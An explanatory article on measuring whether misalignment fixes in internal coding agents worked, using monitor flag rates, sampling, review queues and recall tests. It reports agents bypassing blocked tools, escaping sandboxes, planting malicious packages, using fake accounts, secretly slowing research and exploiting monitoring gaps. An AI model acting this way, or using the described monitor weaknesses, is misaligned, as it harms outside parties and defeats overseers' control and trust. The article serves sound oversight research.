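# Using Monitors of Internal Coding Agents to Measure Whether a Misalignment Fix Worked

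## What internal agent monitors are and what a flag rate could show

Internal agent monitors are automated reviewers that AI companies run on the coding agents their own employees use. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as running commands and editing files. A monitor is a separate model, or a separate run of the same model, that reads an agent's transcript (the record of one session) and judges whether the agent behaved badly. The monitors look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Companies worry about misalignment because they now give agents a good deal of internal work, including safety research and model training, and an agent with that access could do real harm.

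Developers can also use the monitors' flags to check whether a change to training removed a bad habit they had found in their agents. The obvious test is whether the monitor flags the habit less often after the change, but it is harder than it looks to infer from a lower flag rate that the change worked.

### One session and its transcript

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to look up the documentation for a software library and update the team's code to match. The agent tries to fetch a page, but its fetch tool blocks the address. In its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), the agent notes that a link-shortening service would get around the block. It makes a short link, fetches the page through it, finishes the code and reports success without mentioning the workaround. Later, a monitor reads the transcript and flags it as suspicious. A human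 reviewer then decides whether the workaround was a real problem and what to do about it.

The session is invented, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the same trick among four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. The other three were running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. They are far from sabotage, but each would count as an incident, meaning a real case of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, whether or not anyone caught it.

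What a monitor can detect depends on what it reads. An action monitor reads only the agent's actions, which in this session would show a short link and a fetched page, and short links have many innocent uses. A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the agent's reasoning, which here included the reason for the link.

Monitors also differ in when they act. In the session above, the review came after the agent had acted, which is usually called offline monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same sequence, in which monitors review transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then humans examine the flags and choose a response. A blocking monitor acts earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built for its test environments. When the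 classifier detects an agent trying to escape the environment, it stops the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Offline monitoring is simpler to use for measurement, because a blocking monitor changes the behaviour it is recording.

A fix is any change to a model's training, instructions or safeguards meant to reduce a known misbehaviour. For the link-shortening habit, a developer might train the model on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and reward it only for accepting failure. The developer might also instruct the agent not to work around the fetch tool, or put a blocking monitor on the tool, which could prevent the harm without changing what the agent tries to do.

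### Four outcomes and five rates

Each transcript either contains an incident or does not, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The made-up counts below are for a company whose monitor reads all 100,000 of its transcripts in a month.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript contains an incident | Caught: 800 | Missed: 200 |
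| Transcript is harmless | False alarm: 990 | Correctly passed: 98,010 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of incidents the monitor reads that it flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags: 990 out of 99,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain an incident: 800 out of 1,790, or about 45%.
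- The flag rate is the share of monitored transcripts that the monitor flags: 1,790 out of 100,000, or 1.79%.
- The incident rate is the share of all transcripts that contain an incident: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.

A fix is supposed to lower the incident rate, but a developer can read only the flag rate directly from its logs. Measuring precision takes more work, because reviewers have to check the flagged transcripts. Recall and the incident rate are harder still to measure, because both depend on the 200 missed cases, which are unmarked among the 98,210 transcripts the monitor did not flag.

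More than half the flags in this example are false alarms, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a hundred. This happens because harmless transcripts outnumber incidents by 99 to 1. A fix won't reduce these false alarms unless it also changes how the harmless sessions look.

The flag rate depends on both the monitor and the agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives flag rates on internal traffic for two versions of one monitor. The version used early in the model's internal deployment flagged 0.3%. Its replacement, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, flagged 1%. Because the monitor changed, the higher rate doesn't show that agents behaved three times worse.

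### Why developers want evidence from live use

A developer could judge the fix with tests instead of monitoring live traffic. It would build scenarios likely to elicit the old behavior, run the old and new versions of the agent through them, and count how often each version shows that behavior. Developers do run such tests, and tests have a large advantage over live traffic because the tester knows in advance what each scenario contains.

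The weakness of tests is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, usually better. Anthropic found some direct evidence of this when it suppressed the internal representations in Mythos Preview that relate to awareness of being evaluated, then reran a set of behavioural tests. Certain kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, in particular cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests the ordinary tests somewhat understated some kinds of misbehaviour.

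This makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked, as a current dispute shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its evaluations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being evaluated. It would be hard to tell which from more tests of the same kind.

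Monitoring live use seems to avoid the problem of models noticing that they are being tested, because an employee who wants some code updated is not running a test. In its April report, Anthropic called data from monitored internal use "inherently immune" to the risks of evaluation awareness and treated it as the main safeguard against them.

Anthropic cautions that internal use may be less diverse and less adversarial than purpose-built tests, so it may never bring out behaviour that appears only in strange, extreme or novel situations. In one of the company's own exercises, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit, its battery of pre-release tests, did not detect the model. Ordinary internal use would not have triggered the behaviour either, because nobody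 at the company was using agents in that way. Anthropic's monitor did catch the behaviour when it occurred. But a monitor can only flag behaviour that occurs in the traffic it covers, and a new tool or workflow could later trigger behaviour that current traffic does not.

The caveat matters less for checking a fix when the habit is common in everyday work. Agents often hit refused web addresses, so live traffic would give many chances to see whether they still use the link shortener. But if a habit shows up only under unusual pressure, a month of internal traffic without flags is weak evidence that the fix worked.

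### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

A deeper problem with the word "immune" is that the argument depends on models treating real settings as real. Several incidents from 2026 suggest that they may not always do so.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during capture-the-flag security exercises, where the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target's machine. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

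The worst case is Mythos 5, which reached the real internet early in its run and decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software installs. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside machines installed the package. Throughout the run, it mostly described its surroundings as simulated in its chain of thought. When it came across a number of real domains, it took them as signs of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic later showed separate runs of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without context, and those runs judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

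An internal research model did more checking, using roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to consider whether the internet it could reach was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a full replica. A separate run that was shown the same evidence piece by piece judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

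The other two cases involved a different error. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, since the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated but still treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that this was a model "fundamentally confused about what is happening" (*Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*).

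Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake, though Anthropic found no definitive proof either way. Anthropic wrote in August that the models "may have interpreted" signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. By September it was calling this biased reasoning, and conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs to the transcript that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at around 45%. The model abandoned its original route to the upload only after an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet.

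Both readings weaken the immunity claim. If Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation, then models can mistake a live setting for a simulation. If it was rationalising, then a model can use "this is only a simulation" as an excuse in a live setting too. In these cases, talk of a simulation accompanied worse behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

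This doesn't transfer directly to everyday coding work. The models had been told to attack something and misinformed about the internet, whereas a request to update some code involves neither, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the company also suggests that because many training environments are simulations, models may tend to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure, which could happen outside security exercises too. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was fake. That was true in training, but an agent that assumed the same in an employee's session would be wrong.

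It is therefore too strong to call live traffic "immune" to the model suspecting a test. There is good reason to prefer live traffic, because it has no tester's script and so lacks most of the clues that would reveal a test. But we still don't know how the model interprets its situation, and a fix could change that interpretation. For instance, training on deliberately impossible tasks might teach a model to treat every blocked task as an exercise in accepting failure. This is conjecture, but if it happened, flags could fall while real obstacles resembled the training ones and rise again when they no longer did.

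### When the flags fall

The company in the earlier example had 100,000 transcripts and a flag rate of 1.79%. If it ships a fix that halves the number of incidents to 500 and the monitor works as before, the monitor catches 400 of them and raises 995 false alarms. The flag rate drops to about 1.4%.

Now suppose the fix doesn't reduce the incidents. All 1,000 still happen, but the agent's transcripts have changed in some way that halves the monitor's recall, from 80% to 40%. The monitor again catches 400 incidents, with 990 false alarms, and the flag rate again drops to about 1.4%. Precision doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since reviewers would confirm about 29% of the flags in both. The monitor now misses 400 more incidents a month than it did before the fix, but the company sees the same flag rate and precision as if the fix had halved its incidents.

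## Deciding what the monitor sees and what gets counted

In that example, the monitor read every transcript and the company counted each one once. Real pipelines check some traffic closely and some hardly at all, may show the monitor only part of a session, and discard most flags before a person reviews them. All of these choices affect the flag rate, so if a company changes one of them in the month it ships a fix, it can't easily tell whether the fix or the other change altered the rate.

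### Which traffic the monitor reads

Anthropic's April report describes a pipeline in enough detail to use as an example. The company ran two monitors over its internal traffic, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads what the model writes in a single step, including its reasoning and any tool calls. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads the model's input for that step, which for an agent is normally the employee's request and the session so far. How much each monitor reads depends partly on the scaffold, the software that wraps a model and lets it call tools.

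| Internal traffic | Completion-only monitor | Prompt-and-completion monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent scaffolds | All completions with extended thinking | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acts through a tool |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of completions with extended thinking | 0.2% of API traffic |
| All traffic | None | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flagged | Already read | All |

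An exchange here is one prompt with its completion. Extended thinking is a mode in which the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Both monitors cover most but not all internal users.

Random sampling doesn't bias the flag rate, but it does leave fewer incidents to count. Suppose the link-shortening habit turns up 1,000 times a month in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, each time in a single exchange, and the monitor flags 80% of the cases it reads. It will read about two cases a month and flag 1.6 on average. A fix that halves the habit would lower that average to 0.8. Even with no fix, about one month in five would pass without a flag, so a month without flags after the fix is very weak evidence that it worked. In traffic sampled at 25%, the same habit would produce about 200 flags a month before the fix and 100 after it, and the drop would be easy to detect.

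The 25% sample also lets the monitor see more than a quarter of the activity. A session with ten qualifying tool calls has a 94% chance of having at least one sampled (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and the prompt for a late call usually contains the earlier steps. For this reason, Anthropic says the monitor covers the majority of prompts from the common scaffolds. By August it covered roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the company's next risk report.

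This can make a fix look more effective than it is. If the agent makes its short link early in a long session, many later prompts will contain it and the monitor will have many chances to detect it, but if the agent makes the link in its last call, the monitor has only one chance in four of reading it. A fix that trains the agent to give up sooner when it meets an obstacle would shorten its sessions. The monitor would then have fewer chances to detect any remaining misbehaviour, including kinds the fix didn't affect, and that alone could reduce the number of flags.

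Pooling the samples also skews the flag rate toward the traffic that is sampled more heavily. If a company has equal amounts of coding-agent traffic and other API traffic, and the monitor flags 1% of exchanges in the first and 3% in the second, the average across all traffic is 2%. But if the company samples 25% of the coding traffic and 0.2% of the other API traffic, the monitor reads 125 coding exchanges for every API exchange, and the pooled flag rate is just above 1%. A fix that worked only in the other API traffic would barely change that rate. The company has to keep a separate rate for each kind of traffic and weight the rates by volume to get an overall figure.

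The last row of the table matters too, because exchanges that the completion-only monitor has already flagged aren't a random sample. Suppose there are 100,000 exchanges from coding agents. The prompt-and-completion monitor reads 25,000 at random and flags 200. The completion-only monitor flags 1.2% of its traffic, the rate Anthropic published, which sends over another 900 exchanges that weren't in the random sample. If the prompt-and-completion monitor flags a third of those, the total is 500 flags on 25,900 exchanges, or 1.9%. Then someone changes the completion-only monitor to flag fewer exchanges, and it sends over only 450. The total drops to 350 flags on 25,450 exchanges, or 1.4%, even though the agents' behavior and the prompt-and-completion monitor haven't changed. The rate in the random sample stays at 0.8%. Anyone using the pipeline to judge a fix should label each exchange with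 how it reached the prompt-and-completion monitor.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently informed model could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It thinks its models are unlikely to exploit these weaknesses competently unless the prompt gives them the details, partly because the models don't name them when asked to guess. So it treats the gaps roughly as a fixed reduction in recall. If that is right, the gaps do little harm to a before-and-after comparison, because a monitor that misses the same share of incidents in both periods still gives the right ratio between them. But this argument only covers deliberate exploitation by models. The gaps can also change when employees adopt a new tool, or when a model update changes how often agents use extended thinking, which determines whether the completion-only monitor covers a completion.

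### Actions, reasoning and prompts

What the monitor flags also depends on how much of each exchange it reads. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions will catch more sessions like the link-shortening one, so its flag rate will be higher, and most of the extra flags will be correct.

A monitor needs to see the prompt when an action is wrong only because it goes against what someone asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from internal testing. A model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the sandbox meant to keep it offline, and opened a public pull request (a proposed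 change to a shared code repository). A monitor that hadn't seen the Slack instruction might have flagged the sandbox escape, but it would have had no reason to object to the pull request, because coding agents open them routinely.

Including the prompt can also lower the flag rate. If the employee had written "use a short link if the fetch tool refuses", a monitor with the prompt could let the workaround pass, while a completion-only monitor would see an agent planning to get around a block. The two monitors' flag rates therefore measure different things. Anthropic's published rates on internal traffic, 1.2% for the completion-only monitor and 1% for the later prompt-and-completion version, aren't directly comparable because the monitors read different material and sample different traffic.

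Giving a monitor more text doesn't always produce more flags. Anthropic ran newer monitors, which read the chain of thought, on its cybersecurity incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

If the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, the company also has to decide how to count thoughts that the agent never acts on. After a successful fix, the agent might write that a short link would get past the block, decide that this would be wrong, and tell the employee that it couldn't fetch the page. A monitor looking for talk of workarounds may flag this session just as it flagged the old ones. Anthropic wants some flags of this kind, and counts it as a failing that its completion-only monitor sometimes misses clear signs that the model considered a misaligned action and then rejected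 it. Such flags are useful as early warnings, but they make a fix harder to judge, because the agent could stop using workarounds while the number of flags stays the same. Separate labels for "considered", "attempted" and "carried out" would solve most of this, and the incident rate should normally count only the attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

### What counts as one

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions in a session and makes a short link in three of them. This can be counted as three flagged actions or one flagged session. If a fix reduces the short links from three to one, the number of flagged actions falls by two thirds, but the number of flagged sessions stays the same. Both counts are correct, because the action count measures how often the behaviour occurs and the session count measures how many pieces of work it occurs in.

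Converting between per-action and per-session rates is hard because longer sessions have more chances to set off a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, a harmless session of 100 actions has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 50 actions has about a 4.9% chance. These figures assume the errors are independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, which lowers both figures. So a fix that shortens sessions can nearly halve the rate of falsely flagged sessions, and a switch to longer tasks can double it, even if the monitor judges individual actions as accurately as before.

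Anthropic's published 1% is probably the share of exchanges flagged, given that the monitor runs many times over one transcript. If so, the share of sessions with at least one flag could be much larger. With 50 exchanges per session and independent flags, it would be 39%.

Whether one counts incidents or runs can change which model looks worst. The four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated spanned seven evaluation runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one exercise. Opus 4.7 therefore accounts for a quarter of the incidents but more than half of the runs. Those four runs shared a prompt, a target and a configuration mistake, so they are hardly independent evidence about the model. But counting them as one incident would hide that the model attacked the company repeatedly.

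Some misbehaviour spans several sessions. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent grew uneasy, decided to only refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook. A per-session count would include one incident for every agent that followed the note, and a fix that stopped agents from sharing notebooks might cut that count to one without preventing the original decision.

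Sub-agents also complicate the choice of denominator. If each sub-agent has its own transcript, a model that delegates more will produce more transcripts for the same amount of work, and its flag rate per transcript may fall. A rate per employee-assigned task is more reliable, provided the logs link each sub-agent to its task.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss misconduct spread across several actions. OpenAI found this in internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so the model tried again through a series of steps that the check allowed. OpenAI writes that each step "can look acceptable on its own" while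 the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

After several incidents like this, the company paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory (its reasoning and actions) as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

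The model also wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was taking these steps to get around the check. A monitor that read the reasoning at each step might have caught this behavior without seeing the rest of the trajectory. The case for trajectory monitoring is stronger when the agent is less candid, or when the harm comes from drift that isn't visible in any single step.

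Whole-trajectory monitoring raises the count by flagging sequences whose steps would each have passed, and lowers it by merging what might have been a dozen flagged actions into one flagged session. If the monitor can pause the work, it also changes what there is to count, as any blocking monitor does. It can also miss a brief bad act in a very long and otherwise dull transcript. Anthropic's arrangement falls between the two designs, with a monitor that judges one exchange at a time but gets the preceding context in the prompt.

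Companies tend to make this switch while they are also fixing the model, because the same incident reveals the need for both. OpenAI retrained its model to hold on to instructions over long runs in the same overhaul that introduced the trajectory monitor, before it restored limited access. That was sensible, but it means a comparison of raw flag counts from before and after the pause would mix the effects of the two changes. A company can avoid this by running the new monitor over stored transcripts from before the fix, but only if it kept them whole, since a 0.2% sample of scattered exchanges isn't enough.

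### From thousands of flags to fifty reviews

In Anthropic's pipeline, a second stage filters out common sources of false positives before a person sees them, discarding 95% of what the prompt-and-completion monitor flags. A tool then summarises the remaining transcripts in layers, which gives a researcher around 30 summaries to read each week. With the completion-only monitor's flags included, researchers review about 50 trajectories a week by hand and escalate the ones that need it.

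Suppose the prompt-and-completion monitor reads a million exchanges in a week. The volume is invented, but the other numbers are Anthropic's. At a 1% flag rate, the monitor raises 10,000 flags. The second stage leaves 500 of them, and about 30 reach the researcher, or three in every thousand flags.

The filters determine which kinds of incidents get counted. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on the pathways to serious harm covered in its risk report, and says it would have liked to see these cases too. A company tracking mass deletions that month would have counted two at the first stage and none at the last.

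Losing real cases to the filters is a bigger problem for measuring most fixes than it is for Anthropic's purposes. The habits that turn up often enough to measure, such as using a short link to get around a blocked page, are mostly minor. A filter designed to catch sabotage will drop them, and a filter that removes common false alarms may learn to drop them because they are common. Anthropic also updates its filters regularly without checking how each update affects recall, so a habit could disappear from the reviewed cases in the week of a fix just because someone adjusted a filter. It is safer to count the habit among the first-stage flags, before any filtering, and have people check a random sample of those flags.

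Suppose that 300 false alarms survive the filters and enter the review queue every week, along with some number of real incidents, and that reviewers have time for 50 cases. The table compares two ways of choosing the 50. In the middle column, a tool ranks the cases perfectly and reviewers take the 50 most suspicious. In the right-hand column, they draw 50 at random.

| Incidents surviving the filters each week | Confirmed, if reviewers take the top 50 | Confirmed on average, if reviewers draw 50 at random |
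|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 28.6 |
| 200 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 3.8 |

With ranked review, incidents can fall from 400 a week to 50, and the reviewers will still confirm 50. The count starts to fall only when there are fewer incidents than places in the queue. It also wouldn't rise if a fix backfired and doubled the incidents. Real ranking tools make mistakes, so a real count would fluctuate and perhaps fall slightly as incidents became rarer, but for most of the range it would mainly reflect how many hours the reviewers had. Anthropic's queue seems to behave this way. The April report and ai.rud.is's account of the August report both give a figure of about 50 a week, although by August the company had moved the prompt-and-completion monitor to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

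The number of incidents confirmed in a random draw changes with the incident rate, but not in proportion, because the false alarms don't shrink along with the incidents. Multiplying the confirmed share by the queue size corrects for this. If reviewers confirm an average of 12.5 out of 50 cases from a queue of 400, the queue holds about 100 incidents. The drawback is that reviewers spend most of their time on less alarming cases and can easily miss the one session a week that needs attention. A company could split the reviews and use, say, 35 on the worst cases and 15 on a random draw, though 15 a week is a small sample and would take a couple of months to show much.

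Human reviewers can also be wrong. When Anthropic examined how flawed training environments had slipped through its checks, it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. Those reviewers were judging environments rather than agents' sessions, but people who read many false alarms in a row are liable to make the same mistake with sessions.

### Traffic outside the monitor's reach

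Sampling at least leaves a known share of the traffic unread. In several cases from 2026, the gap was unplanned and went unnoticed for a time.

The clearest example involves an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged and whose agents weren't covered by the company's offline monitoring. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass, though its offline monitoring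 still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

When an employee's sessions aren't logged, they are missing from both the count of sessions and the count of incidents, so the gap doesn't show up in the flag rate. The missing sessions probably aren't typical, because people with unusual access and set-ups are more likely than most to fall outside standard logging. For measurement, this possible bias is a bigger problem than the lost transcripts.

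A control can also stop working without its own statistics showing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological risks didn't run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of flags, so for eleven months there were no flags to review. Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These classifiers screen conversations, but a monitor of coding agents could fail the same way. A dashboard that shows zero flags should therefore also show how many transcripts the monitor read. Otherwise, a monitor that found nothing in 50,000 transcripts looks the same as one that read none.

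Searches of old transcripts have the same weakness. In July Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise, and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could affirm that these were the only ones. The company had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

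Testing the scan on known cases within the 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have exposed the error, since the missing transcripts had never been in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July scan gave, but it covers only incidents that leave those signs of internet access, and it doesn't give a count of milder ones.

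In April, Anthropic's routine offline monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or most evaluations. At the end of August, the company said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal agent use of its frontier models. It acknowledged that until then it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

Better coverage like this can make a successful fix look like a failure. The invented company from the previous section halved its incidents, and its flag rate fell from 1.79% to about 1.4% of 100,000 transcripts. Suppose that in the same month it extends monitoring to 50,000 evaluation transcripts, where agents meet more obstacles and the monitor flags 4%. This adds 2,000 flags to the original 1,395 and raises the overall flag rate to about 2.3%, higher than before the fix. To see the improvement,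 the company has to keep reporting the rate for the original 100,000 transcripts separately.

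## Measuring how many incidents the monitor misses

Even a company that keeps its coverage and counting rules fixed doesn't know how many incidents its monitor misses. Reviewing the flags gives it only the incident rate multiplied by recall. In the invented company's first month, reviewers who checked every flag would confirm 800 incidents in 100,000 transcripts, or 0.8%. An incident rate of 1% with 80% recall would produce that figure, as would 2% with 40% or 8% with 10%, and the logs could look identical in all three cases.

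To separate the two numbers, the company needs known positives, which are transcripts it already knows contain the behaviour. It runs the monitor over them and counts how many it flags. Known positives that resemble the incidents in live traffic are hard to find. A company can write them, train a model to produce them, or collect them from past incidents, staff reports and checks of unflagged traffic. The recall figure can differ a lot depending on which source it uses.

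### Synthetic transcripts

Synthetic transcripts are the easiest to get in bulk. To test its completion-only monitor, Anthropic prompted a "helpful-only" model, which rarely refuses harmful requests, to play a misaligned character in high-stakes coding, infrastructure and alignment work. Each test case was a single completion with its reasoning, and the monitor flagged 72% of the cases.

The 72% figure may understate the monitor's recall for the purpose of judging a fix. Some of the misses were misaligned actions that the model considered and then rejected, and a company that counts only attempts wouldn't call those incidents.

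The 72% figure is also per completion, and a bad session usually gives the monitor several chances to flag it. With three independent chances, the monitor would flag about 98% of bad sessions. But the chances aren't independent, since a monitor that doesn't flag a short link in one completion probably won't flag it in the next. Recall per session is therefore likely to be between 72% and 98%.

The prompt-and-completion monitor did better on a different synthetic set, flagging 100% of transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, up from 92% for its earlier version. The perfect score may mean that the monitor is very good or that the test is easy. People who write examples of misbehaviour tend to make it obvious, partly because they have to label it afterwards.

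Anthropic describes a similar problem with SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret side task. Because the side task is in the agent's prompt, the agent may be more likely to mention it than it would a hidden motive of its own. The monitor flagged 97% of side-task attempts by agents that used extended thinking. An agent that uses a link shortener out of habit may write nothing about it, which would leave the monitor with much less evidence.

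Synthetic cases are often shorter than real sessions too. Anthropic tested the effect of length by putting 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript in front of the cases in its internal evaluation set, which mixes synthetic and real transcripts. The monitor flagged 87% of them, and the same share with 400,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't give a rate for this set without the padding, so it isn't clear how much the extra length reduced recall. On MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases that Anthropic ran three times each, putting 200,000 harmless tokens in front lowered recall from 87% to 63%. If length matters that much in live traffic, a fix that makes agents give up sooner could raise the monitor's recall on each exchange it reads, even as it reduces the number of exchanges.

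These sets mostly contain sabotage and scheming, which is their biggest limitation for checking a fix. A monitor could flag every one of those transcripts and still miss most short links. To measure recall for the link-shortening habit, a company has to build a set for it, for instance by running the old version of the agent on tasks with blocked pages and keeping the sessions where it shortened links. The transcripts would have the agent's own style of reasoning, although the agent might still recognise the tasks as tests.

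### Models trained to misbehave

Anthropic also ran its completion-only monitor on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to undermine the company, but not to hide that they were doing so. The monitor flagged all three, nearly always on more than one completion.

The memory-file model from the first section, which the pre-deployment audit missed and the monitor caught, was a harder test. Researchers chose its behaviour to be difficult for an audit to find, and audits had detected the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises of this kind. But the monitor's task was easier than the audit's, because the audit had to create the situation that triggered the bugs, while the monitor only had to recognise bugs that were already there. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to disguise what it was doing. The result is good evidence that monitoring can catch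 problems that testing misses, but it isn't an estimate of recall, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of the model's bad transcripts the monitor flagged.

Models deliberately trained to misbehave tend to do so often and for a reason that shows up in their writing, whereas everyday incidents are more likely to be brief and half-considered. A thousand transcripts from one deliberately trained model are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they all come from the same training and a monitor that catches one will probably catch most of the rest. Recall can be far lower against deliberate evasion. Outside testers found strategies that Anthropic's monitor rarely caught and, as METR reports, new weaknesses in OpenAI's system.

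### Past incidents and small samples

Testing a monitor on real incidents avoids the problem of artificial transcripts, but companies have few incidents to use. Anthropic used seven internal transcripts it had picked out for reckless behaviour or security risk. The earlier version of the prompt-and-completion monitor flagged six, and the later version, which writes out its reasoning first, flagged five.

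Five out of seven is 71%, but with so few cases the true recall could be very different. An exact 95% interval gives the range of recall values that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from 29% to 96%, because a monitor with 29% recall would flag five or more of seven transcripts only 2.5% of the time, and one with 96% recall would flag five or fewer just as rarely. The table gives the same interval for Anthropic's other tests with public sample sizes.

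| Known positives | Earlier version | Later version | 95% interval, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 29% to 96% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Successful secret side tasks on Minimal-LinuxBench (69 cases) | 70% | 93% | 84% to 98% |
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming transcripts | 92% | 100% | No sample size given |
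| Internal evaluation set with 200,000 harmless tokens in front | 81% | 87% | No sample size given |

The later version looks better on everything in the table except the real transcripts, where it dropped from six to five. That drop is no reason to think it got worse, since both versions judged the same seven transcripts and a single verdict could explain the difference. The gain on Minimal-LinuxBench, a private benchmark that Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use than SHADE-Arena, is much more convincing. The earlier version's interval on that benchmark is about 57% to 80%, which doesn't overlap with the later version's.

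It is also hard to tell whether real transcripts are harder for the monitor than synthetic ones. The later version missed two of the seven real transcripts and none of the synthetic ones. If the two kinds were equally hard, both misses would fall among the real transcripts about 6% of the time with a synthetic set of 20, and about 1% of the time with a set of 50.

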